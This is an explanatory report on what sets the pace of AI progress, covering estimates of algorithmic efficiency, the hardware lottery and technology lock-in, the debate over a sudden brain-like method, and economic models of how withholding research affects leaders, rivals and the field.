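# How publication norms, specialised hardware and engineering know-how affect the pace of AI progress

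## What sets the pace of AI progress and what can hold it back

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on how much computation developers can pay for, how well their methods use it, and what data their models learn from. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers automatically from examples. The best-known models today are large language models, which first learn to predict text. With further training, they learn to follow instructions, write code and work through problems step by step.

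The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, lists the same three inputs (compute, algorithms and data) and finds that all of them have grown dramatically. Most discussion of the future of AI extrapolates from that growth. Chips that suit some methods better than others, skills that are hard to write down, and results that developers keep to themselves might alter it.

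### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth in training compute into two parts. The compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5× a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5× a year for the past decade. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 4× a year for the largest training runs, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the figure nearer 5×.

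Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's test scores with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations last year and now uses four times as much compute with the new method. The new model should perform about as well as last year's method would have with 12 × 10²⁵ operations, so effective compute has risen twelvefold.

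The same multiplication gives a rough idea of how much progress could slow. If secrecy or unsuitable chips cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3× to 2× while compute kept growing at 4×, effective compute would grow 8× a year instead of 12×. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so progress would slow by about a sixth. If efficiency stopped improving altogether, progress would slow by about 44%. These are calculations, not forecasts, but they show that the size of the yearly efficiency gain limits how far anything that acts only on methods can slow the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not.

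### How fast efficiency improves

Nobody observes efficiency directly, so AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the growth in capability and subtracting what extra compute explains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technical progress, by subtracting what extra capital and labour explain from the growth in output. Any error in the compute figures therefore becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

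For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. It came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Two analyses from December 2025 used different methods and estimated faster progress.

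Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is the return to extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. With *k* fixed at 0.168, the models at the capability frontier showed *b* rising by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is *k*. It rests on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and Ho and colleagues could not say why they differ.

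The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, took a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a composite benchmark, it identified the models that successively reached that score with less compute and drew a line through them. The slopes implied that the compute needed fell by about 60× a year on a weighted average and 16× at the median, though individual slopes ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, an xAI model that used a great deal of compute; a week later, a rival matched its score with an estimated tenth as much. MIRI acknowledges in the full post that no discovery made in that week explains the difference. When a critic objected that such models drove the result, a rerun without two of them still gave a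 weighted average of 44× and a median of 16×. The critic dropped that objection but still doubted the method, and forecast a fall of about 13× in a year for one score level, which is a good deal closer to MIRI's figure than to the older estimate.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's number measures catch-up, or how fast the cost of reaching a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Latecomers have an advantage because they know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Progress at the frontier is a different quantity and is harder to measure, because it requires estimating what an old method would have achieved with more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

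Other approaches produce lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to run models at a fixed benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year, and attributed about 3× to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and got about 1.6×. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Ho gave a personal best guess of 10× but described the evidence as shoddy.

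| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× on later data |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the capability frontier | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | The most efficient models of their time | about 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60×; overall judgement 20× | 2–200× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running models | about 3× | not given |
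| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | about 1.6× | not given |
| Epoch AI | All training, by judgement | about 10× | 2–50× |

These numbers support an estimate little more precise than "several times a year". At 3× a year, the training compute needed to match a given model falls to a ninth in two years, while at 60× it falls to 1/3,600. *The Closing Window* (2026), which quotes the same range, points out that laws triggered by a fixed amount of training compute would have to lower their thresholds at the same rate.

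It is also unclear where the gains come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies a millionfold improvement, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

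The other explanation is that some methods help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and by 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far fewer than a modern training run uses, so extending the pattern to the frontier is an extrapolation. If it holds there, a developer without much compute gains little from learning the leader's best method, so keeping that method secret does little to slow that developer.

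### Hardware fit, know-how and withholding

Hardware fit is how well a method's calculations match what existing chips and software do fast. Today's AI chips are extremely good at multiplying large grids of numbers and much less good at irregular work. If an established method keeps a chip busy at 60% of its top speed, and a new one needs half as many operations but reaches only 15%, the new method takes twice as long. A good idea can lose out for years because it fits existing hardware poorly, which researchers call the hardware lottery. Gundlach reports that savings in operations have tracked savings in actual running time well. This is good evidence that the methods the field adopted saved time in practice, but we can't infer much from it about the methods the field dropped, perhaps because they ran badly.

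Know-how is practical skill in building and training models that papers do not fully convey. Large training runs go wrong in ways that textbooks don't list, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring them as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. A developer can publish all its documents and still keep most of this know-how, because it is in the heads of its staff.

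Developers withhold a method, model or measurement when they choose to keep it private or delay its release. The reason may be profit, safety or national security, or just that writing up the work takes effort.

The effects of know-how and withholding are hard to separate in the data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, came closest to measuring their combined effect. They attributed differences in benchmark scores among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's identity, and factors specific to each model. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The developer's identity explained 14–18% of the differences in performance, and the two most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, each got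 about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. At the frontier, though, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

That last result is the best single reason to doubt that secret methods decide who leads, but it has weaknesses. The compute figures for the big proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, though the main finding held when Mertens and colleagues left those out. The study excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have led the field since. The "secret sauce" also combines secret methods with engineering skill, good data and access to a strong teacher model. Microsoft's score may owe a lot to its data, since its small Phi models are a standard example of what training on machine-written text can do. Two models from the same company could differ 41-fold in efficiency, which suggests that developers do not fully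 control their own methods.

### What a developer can keep back

"Openness" covers several separate decisions. Much of the later debate starts from Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which separated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A post for the Future of Life Institute distinguished technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as forecasts and goals, and argued for judging the two separately. A slightly different division is more useful for understanding the pace of progress.

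Ideas leak most easily because they can be conveyed in a sentence. Recipes and settings are the details that make an idea work, such as the mix of data, the order of the training stages, and hundreds of tuned numbers. They are hard to rediscover. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a rival who hears the idea may still need most of that compute. Code saves an outsider the work of implementing the idea, and includes kernels, which are small programs tuned to get the most out of a particular chip.

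Anyone who has a trained model's weights can use its capabilities without knowing how the developer produced them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) therefore treats the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. A thief who has the methods and enough compute can build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one. Some developers publish their weights, and these open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

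Measurements include test scores, the compute a training run used, and how much of a company's own research its models now do. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the last one, and accept that companies might share some of the figures only with auditors or governments.

The newest item on the list is the reasoning text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A developer can show it in full, show a summary or hide it. The text is unusually good training material for competitors because it contains the steps as well as the result, and it also gives safety researchers a record of how the model reached its answer.

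### Pace, gap and public knowledge

Arguments about secrecy often go wrong because the two sides have different effects in mind. Secrecy can change how soon anyone reaches a given capability, how far the leader is ahead of its followers, and how fast the public, including governments and outside scientists, learns what already exists.

The frontier, the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, and public knowledge can move in opposite directions. If a developer hides its model's reasoning text, its own research continues as before, so the frontier advances at the same pace, at least at first. But the gap widens because rivals lose material for distillation, and public knowledge suffers because outside researchers lose a way to check the model. If a developer instead publishes its full test scores but nothing about its methods, the public learns more, and the gap may narrow because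 rivals now know the result is achievable. A developer that finishes a powerful model and withholds it for six months has advanced the frontier without outsiders noticing, and researchers who date progress by public releases would wrongly record a slowdown.

Openness has mixed effects too. Bostrom noted in slides from January 2017 that it reduces the gap between the leading developer and the others. Whether that is good depends on what one fears more, a single company far ahead or several close together.

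MIRI's efficiency estimate of 16× to 60× describes how fast followers catch up with the leaders, and should not be read as the speed of the frontier. Followers caught up that fast in years when they could query the leaders' models and download many others. Under tighter secrecy the rate might have been lower, but the studies can't be used to estimate how much lower.

No experiment can settle how much open publication affects the pace of AI progress, because nobody can compare two AI fields with the same money, chips and talent, only one of which publishes freely. Companies became more secretive during the same years in which budgets, staff numbers and competition all grew, so the effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI faces a smaller version of this problem even when measuring efficiency, because there is no record of how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques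 of its day.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has limits. An economic model can show the direction of an effect if its assumptions hold, but little about its size. A benchmark can measure how fast a method runs on a given chip, but it cannot test a method that nobody developed because the chip did not suit it. Engineers' logs are detailed, but they come from a few projects whose owners chose to release them. Publication counts can show what companies have stopped publishing, but not how the missing papers would have affected other people's work. The time rivals take to match a result measures the gap directly, though only for results that eventually became public. Older episodes from patent law and wartime research sometimes provide a proper comparison group, but they are not about AI. Experts inside the companies know the most, but many are not free to share what they know.

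## Theory: when hardware fit keeps an older method ahead

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a new idea in computing needs several things to go right at once. A good idea can look like a bad one if the right chip or programming language is missing.

### Ideas that had to wait for a machine

Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837. He never built it, partly because he struggled to make parts precise enough. Other people rediscovered its main ideas, such as conditional branching, about a century later, when they had the electronics to demonstrate them.

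Hooker's main example is the neural network, the family of methods behind today's AI. By the 1960s, researchers had invented backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each of a network's weights. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. Hooker counts about three decades between the invention of most of these components and the wide acceptance of deep (many-layered) networks.

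Hooker blames much of the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU works through instructions more or less in order and fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which multiply one grid of numbers by another. Suitable hardware can do the many small calculations involved at the same time, but on a CPU they used up the memory channel's capacity before the networks got deep.

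Some companies built parallel computers in the 1980s. The best known, the Connection Machine, suited logic programming better than neural networks, and its maker went bankrupt after its government funding ran out. Graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel chips sold for video games, eventually worked for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

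Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited hand-written logical rules. Anyone who wanted to build a neural network had to work in a lower-level language such as C++, with little shared code to start from.

The cat experiments are good evidence that hardware fit matters, because the two teams did the same task only a year apart. The thirty-year delay is weaker evidence. Chips of every kind became much faster in that time and large collections of labelled images appeared, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the wrong type of chip. Neural network researchers were also lucky that gamers had paid for the GPU, since those who tried to make their own chips in the early 1990s could not afford to keep revising them.

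### When fewer operations take longer

The time a calculation takes on a chip is

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical top speed that the program reaches in practice. If an old and a new method run on the same chip, the peak speed cancels out, and the new method is faster only if

old operations ÷ new operations > old utilisation ÷ new utilisation.

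In words, the saving in operations has to exceed the ratio of the two utilisations.

Suppose an established method needs 10²⁵ operations and runs at 40% utilisation, while a new method needs a third as many operations but reaches only 8%. On 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the old method finishes in about 29 days and the new one in about 48, roughly 1.7 times as long. The new method would break even if it needed only a fifth as many operations as the old one, or if engineers could raise its utilisation to about 13%.

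An AI chip gets most of its advertised speed from units that only multiply matrices, so utilisation is low when a method can't use them. It is also low when a method leaves the chip waiting for data. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design that aimed to fix known weaknesses in how convolutional networks handle rotated objects. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual steps ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done better on chips that suited them.

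### Paying to make a new method fast

Engineers can improve utilisation by writing new kernels or rearranging a method's steps to suit the chip, as they did with FlashAttention (for one slow step of the transformer) and Mamba (a rival to the transformer). If they raise the new method's utilisation in the example from 8% to 20%, its training time falls from 48 days to 19, a third less than the old method needs.

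Somebody has to pay for that work before anyone knows whether the method is any good. Say that a training run with the old method costs $3 million, so the tuned method saves $1 million a run, and that the kernels cost $2 million to write. If the method is certain to work at full scale, the kernels pay for themselves after two runs. If it has one chance in ten of working, they need twenty. More generally, the investment makes sense when

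*p* × *n* × *s* > *F*

where *p* is the probability that the method works, *n* is the number of runs that will use it, *s* is the saving per run, and *F* is the fixed cost.

The fixed cost of a new chip is much larger. Hooker estimated that developing one takes $30–80 million and two to three years, and reported that a chip is viable only if its use lasts more than three years. With the same saving per run, a $50 million chip needs fifty runs to break even if success is certain, and five hundred if the chance of success is one in ten. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on training could recover the chip's cost from a single success, but a university group with an unusual idea could not. Chip designers therefore work on speeding up methods that already have customers.

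### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled what happens when each new user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next. He circulated an early version as a working paper, but economists usually cite the version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models people who arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Someone who prefers A gets a payoff of *a* + *r* × *n*(A) from choosing A and *b* + *r* × *n*(B) from choosing B, where *a* is larger than *b*, *n* counts the people who have already chosen each technology, and *r* is the payoff each earlier adopter adds. For people who prefer B, *a* and *b* are swapped.

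While the numbers of adopters are close, everyone follows their own preference and the lead drifts at random. If *r* is positive, one technology eventually gets so far ahead that all new users choose it, even those who initially preferred the other. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which the initial preference is worth 2 points and every ten adopters add 1 point, so once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone after that chooses it.

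Neither technology is better for everyone in that case. Arthur also considered one in which everybody has the same payoffs and B improves faster than A:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second person and doesn't change B, so every later person also chooses A. If everyone had chosen B, the group's total payoff would have been higher after about 60 adoptions. Nobody makes a mistake, given that each person considers only their own payoff.

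The same process is visible in AI. Each team that trains transformers on GPUs adds to the stock of tuned kernels, fixed bugs and experienced engineers, and its spending helps fund the next GPU. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers, write on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, that people don't use other kinds of hardware because it lacks support, and that this lack of use keeps it from gaining support.

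Puffert's account of railway gauges explains how an older method's advantage can outlast the equipment it was suited to. None of the track or rolling stock of the early nineteenth century is still in use, but railways still use the gauge of that time, because new track and rolling stock have to fit what is already there. AI developers replace chips every few years, but the new chips have to run existing software well, and new methods have to run on existing chips.

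The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that people can see a bad outcome coming and have reason to prevent it. An owner of B could sell it below cost to early adopters and raise the price later. With the payoffs in the table, this would be fairly cheap at the start. The owner would have to make up a shortfall of 6 points for the first adopter and less for each later one, a total of about 60 points, before B could compete without the subsidy. If A already had 80 adopters, the subsidy would total about 330 points.

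Arthur's model leaves out such sponsors, and AI has several. Google designs its own chips, and Nvidia has a reason to support a promising new method if that would sell more GPUs. But a sponsor has to know which method to back. Puffert replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that lock-in usually happens when people can't foresee the payoffs, as seems to be the case in AI research.

Their other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that anyone who claims a better technology lost must show that it was better. The textbook case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly kept out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. For AI methods such as capsule networks, evidence of superiority is missing.

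### What specialisation does to the pace

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, describes a hardware lottery in which specialised chips speed up work on methods that suit them and may delay methods that do not. Text diffusion, an alternative to the usual way of generating text, is its example of a method that may be delayed because it lacks efficient hardware.

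The break-even condition helps show when the harm from delaying a new method outweighs the benefit of faster hardware. Suppose chipmakers double the speed of matrix multiplication and change nothing else. The established method now trains twice as fast. An unusual method that used to need a fivefold saving in operations to compete now needs a tenfold saving, so developers will reject an idea with an eightfold saving that they would once have adopted.

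Rejecting the idea is the right choice at that moment. On the earlier chip, the eightfold idea would have made training 1.6 times faster, while the new chip makes training 2 times faster without it. As long as the new chip is no worse at other work, specialisation shuts out an idea only when it has made the established method faster than the idea would have been on the earlier chip. Any loss comes later, and depends on whether the rejected idea, like technology B, would have kept improving after the established method stopped improving. Chip designers can also cause a more direct loss by taking space from general-purpose circuits to fit in more matrix units.

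Hooker suspected in 2020 that the established approach was nearing its limits. The returns to adding parameters were falling in many subfields, and the human brain does far more with far less energy and data. Developers have since made a great deal of further progress with that approach, which suggests that investing in specialised chips was reasonable but doesn't show what the same money would have achieved with other methods.

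Some of the delay is also avoidable. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on language research in the era of large models, points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. Support for sparsity (skipping calculations that involve zeros) came about in roughly this way. Hooker expected chips to catch up with sparse methods because researchers widely agreed that these methods would be useful. This approach is much harder for an idea that most of the field doubts.

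### Whether matrix multiplication is general enough

Many engineers think that the hardware lottery matters less than it used to, because almost anything can be written as a series of matrix multiplications. Rewriting a problem this way, which Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call "MatMul-reduction", lets a researcher benefit immediately from decades of work on compilers and chips. If everyone uses similar machines, ideas are also compared on more equal terms, and deep learning may have won simply because it improves reliably with more compute.

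Rewriting a problem to suit the hardware can add a lot of unnecessary computation, though. Consider a network in which only some of the connections matter for any given input. A program can calculate just those connections, which is irregular work, or calculate all of them as one big matrix multiplication and discard the rest. Suppose utilisation is 40% for the regular version and 8% for the irregular one, as in the earlier example. The irregular version must then do less than a fifth of the arithmetic to be faster. If a quarter of the connections matter, the regular version is faster. If one in a hundred matters, the irregular version is twenty times faster despite its lower utilisation.

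So the reply works well for modest departures from current methods. It is weaker for methods that would skip nearly all of the arithmetic, because their savings could be big enough to make them worth using on existing chips. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give an example from outside AI training. An algorithm called the k-d tree sped up the search for similar items some 30,000-fold, roughly as much as four decades of faster chips did, and a fivefold loss of utilisation would hardly reduce the benefit of a gain that large.

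They remain worried because nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces neatly to matrix multiplication. Their preferred remedy is to make the successful chips more programmable, which is how GPUs came to be used beyond graphics.

### A sudden change of method

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that a vastly more efficient method exists and that somebody will eventually find it. In 2025 he argued that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. It must be simple enough for a small genome to specify, yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Neuroscientists don't yet know how it works. Byrnes believes, though he doesn't argue the point at length, that large language models lack this core of intelligence and will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is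 much better than humans at working out almost anything.

If he is right, a very capable AI could arrive suddenly and with little compute. He expects human-level training to need about a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. He expects no more than about 30 person-years of research, and at most two years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. He thinks the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away.

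Byrnes doubts that poor hardware fit will be a serious obstacle to a newer method. He accepts that GPUs would not be the ideal chip for it but expects them to work well enough after some software development, which he thinks researchers would do early, while the method still looked unimportant. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave 75% odds that a single high-end gaming GPU could run a human-level AI once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

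The break-even condition mostly supports Byrnes. With a thousandfold saving in operations, a new method would match an old one that runs at 40% utilisation even if its own utilisation were only 0.04%. Poor hardware fit would still affect who could use the new method. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². Ten Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do this in about two months at 40% utilisation. At 0.4%, they would take about sixteen years, and finishing in two months would require a thousand chips. A large company could easily get that many, but it would be difficult for the small group Byrnes has in mind.

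Utilisation might be low. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming GPU reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second only when it multiplies dense matrices, while the brain's activity is highly sparse. Comparing the GPU's peak speed directly with the brain's therefore ignores hardware fit. Others in the debate expected that programmers could adapt almost any design to GPUs, though one thought this might take years.

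People who expect gradual progress disagree more fundamentally with Byrnes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers will have a weaker version of any new method before the full one, that they will probably combine it with language models, and that it will first become useful on very large clusters. By the time anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, he argues, others will have spent more than a year using a less efficient version to automate much of AI research. He also doubts that a simple core makes a method quick to develop. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in about thirty pages, but getting from there to today's systems took many years of work.

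Another critic added that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own. A third participant replied that this might not help people who copy the finished algorithm, just as someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes accepts that early versions of a brain-like method will work badly. He claims the method won't do anything language models can't until it is nearly complete, because it has to learn from scratch instead of imitating human text. Greenblatt thinks developers could add imitation, but Byrnes thinks this would hold the method back. No experiment has settled the disagreement. Greenblatt's position has more precedent, since Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier.

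Lock-in makes the disagreement matter more. If partial versions of a new method are useful, companies will pay for the kernels and later the chips, and the method will improve in public view. If they are not, hardly anyone will invest in the method while language models on GPUs keep getting better, and it will have to beat a higher standard each year to attract attention. The change would then come later. It would also be more abrupt, because millions of chips able to run the successful version would already exist.

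## Theory: how withholding affects the leader, its rivals and the field

A developer that withholds a result gains an advantage over its rivals, who can't build on it, but may lose the improvements they would have made. Whether the whole field slows down depends on how much researchers rely on each other's results, and on whether the chance to keep results private leads companies to spend more on research.

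### The knowledge production function

Economists describe the output of research with an equation called the knowledge production function. Paul Romer proposed an influential version in 1990, and Charles Jones generalised it in 1995:

new ideas per year = *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*L* is research effort, which in AI includes compute for experiments as well as staff. *A* is the stock of ideas that researchers can already draw on, and *θ* is a constant that sets the scale.

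The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling effort doubles the number of ideas. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling effort produces only about 1.7 times as many, because some of the extra researchers work on problems that others are already solving.

The exponent *φ* describes the net effect of old ideas on the search for new ones. Earlier ideas can help, as when a better way to run small experiments speeds up later work, but earlier researchers have also made the easy discoveries. When *φ* is below 1, ideas get harder to find in economists' usual sense that a constant research effort adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas each year. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, the same effort yields only twice as many new ideas a year when the stock is four times as large, so the percentage growth rate halves.

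Spillovers, the benefits that one developer's research gives to others, enter the textbook equation through *A*. The equation assumes that all researchers share one stock of knowledge. If developers withhold results, each has its own stock, made up of its own discoveries and any of the others' work that reaches it.

If five equal labs each produce one unit of ideas a year and 90% of the others' work reaches each lab, each can draw on 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6 units from that year. If only 30% does, each can draw on 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Each lab then has less than half as much to build on, even though the labs do the same amount of research. If that ratio persists and *φ* is 0.5, each lab's output will be about 31% lower than it would have been with open publication. If *φ* is 0.2, it will be about 14% lower. These values of *φ* are only illustrations, because estimates of AI's algorithmic progress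 are too uncertain to determine it precisely.

Using a single *φ* also understates the harm from withholding. Withholding removes the help that earlier ideas give, but it doesn't bring back the easy discoveries already made. A lab that hasn't heard of a result may find it again quickly, but the field gains nothing new. If a fifth of each lab's work repeats something another lab has already finished in private, the five labs add four new units a year instead of five.

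Each lab still has a reason to withhold. If one lab cuts what it shares to 30% while the others stay open, it can still draw on 4.6 units, while each rival can draw on 4.0. If all five labs make the same cut, each can draw on only 2.2.

When labs are unequal, general secrecy can slow them all down and still increase the leader's advantage. Suppose a leader produces three units of research and four followers produce half a unit each. If every lab shares 90% of its output, the leader can draw on 4.8 units and each follower on 4.55, so they are almost level. If every lab shares only 30%, the leader can draw on 3.6 units and each follower on 1.85. The leader's total has fallen by a quarter and each follower's by more than half.

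### What a delay is worth

Much withholding is temporary. Google DeepMind, for instance, has reportedly held back some papers for six months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, in six months. A developer whose methods were six months ahead of its rivals' could therefore match their models with a little over half the compute.

That figure of 1.7 is a ceiling for a typical six months, because it assumes that the developer made all of the field's progress itself and that nobody else found any of it in the meantime. A developer responsible for a fifth of the progress would gain only about 12% from hiding its share. A single exceptional discovery could be worth more than the ceiling. The ceiling would also be higher if efficiency improved faster, reaching about 3.2 at 10× a year.

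Growth in compute shortens the leader's advantage in time. If effective compute grows 12× a year, as in the earlier example, a developer gains a factor of 1.7 in less than three months. A rival with equal compute but six-month-old methods is therefore less than three months behind overall.

If followers always learn of new methods six months late, their methods can still improve as fast as the leader's, just six months behind. Delays slow the field when one lab's next step depends on another lab's last one. If each step takes a year of work and labs publish it six months after finishing, the lab that finished a step can start the next one immediately, while any other lab must wait for publication and so takes 18 months. If half of all steps pass from one lab to another, the average step takes 15 months and progress is a fifth slower than with immediate publication.

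### Secrecy as a reason to spend more

A company that has to share everything it discovers may not earn enough to pay for the research. Bostrom traces this argument to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Free access to existing ideas is efficient today, but some monopoly profit may be necessary to pay for new ones.

In the five-lab example, with *φ* at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.75, each lab would need about 64% more research effort to make up for the fall from 4.6 units to 2.2. If secrecy raised profits enough to pay for more than that, the field would speed up. Otherwise the field would slow down, even if every lab spent more than before.

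Companies still have reasons to do research when they publish the results. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing. Doing research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to understand what others discover. Some inventors own something that the new idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a technique for opening up ore deposits it already owns. The company profits even if other mines copy the technique. An AI developer with a very large stock of chips is in a similar position when it publishes a better way to use them. Talented researchers, especially young ones, also like to work where they can publish and build a reputation.

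An established leader has less to gain from inventing because its next invention would partly replace the profits it already earns. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, modelled how this changes over the life of a patent. In the model, companies invest more in research as the patent's expiry approaches, and patent rules that protect the leader too much slow innovation. A leader in AI that expects its methods to leak soon has a similar reason to hurry.

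Protection can be profitable even if it doesn't work well. Henry, an economist at Sciences Po, modelled companies that pay to make their products hard to reverse-engineer. In the model, the most profitable protection for the inventor is generally expensive and doesn't protect well. Developers may therefore keep investing in secrecy even when rivals regularly get past it.

### When imitation helps the innovator

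*Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) argued that a firm can gain from being copied. Its model has two firms. If only one does research, it makes the next invention with probability *p*₁. If both do, at least one succeeds with a higher probability *p*₂, because they try different approaches. Without patents, each firm can copy the other's invention, and competition leaves each with a share *s* of the invention's value, at most a half.

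When there is only one invention to make, being copied lowers a firm's expected profit. Suppose the invention is worth $10 million and each firm spends $1 million on an attempt. One firm has a 50% chance of success, and with two firms there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. A firm alone in the market has an expected profit of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = $4 million. If a rival also does research and they split the value equally, the firm's expected profit is 0.75 × 10 ÷ 2 − 1 = $2.75 million.

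If each invention makes the next one possible, research ends when nobody makes the next step. On average, a firm alone gets one invention from two attempts, while two firms get three from four attempts.

| Innovator's expected profit | One invention | A chain of inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | $4 million | $8 million |
| With a rival that copies and also does research | $2.75 million | $11 million |

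The innovator gets half the value of a chain of innovations that is three times as long. Bessen and Maskin suggest that their result could explain why Apple, then the leading maker of personal computers, placed full-page newspaper advertisements in 1981 to welcome IBM's first personal computer.

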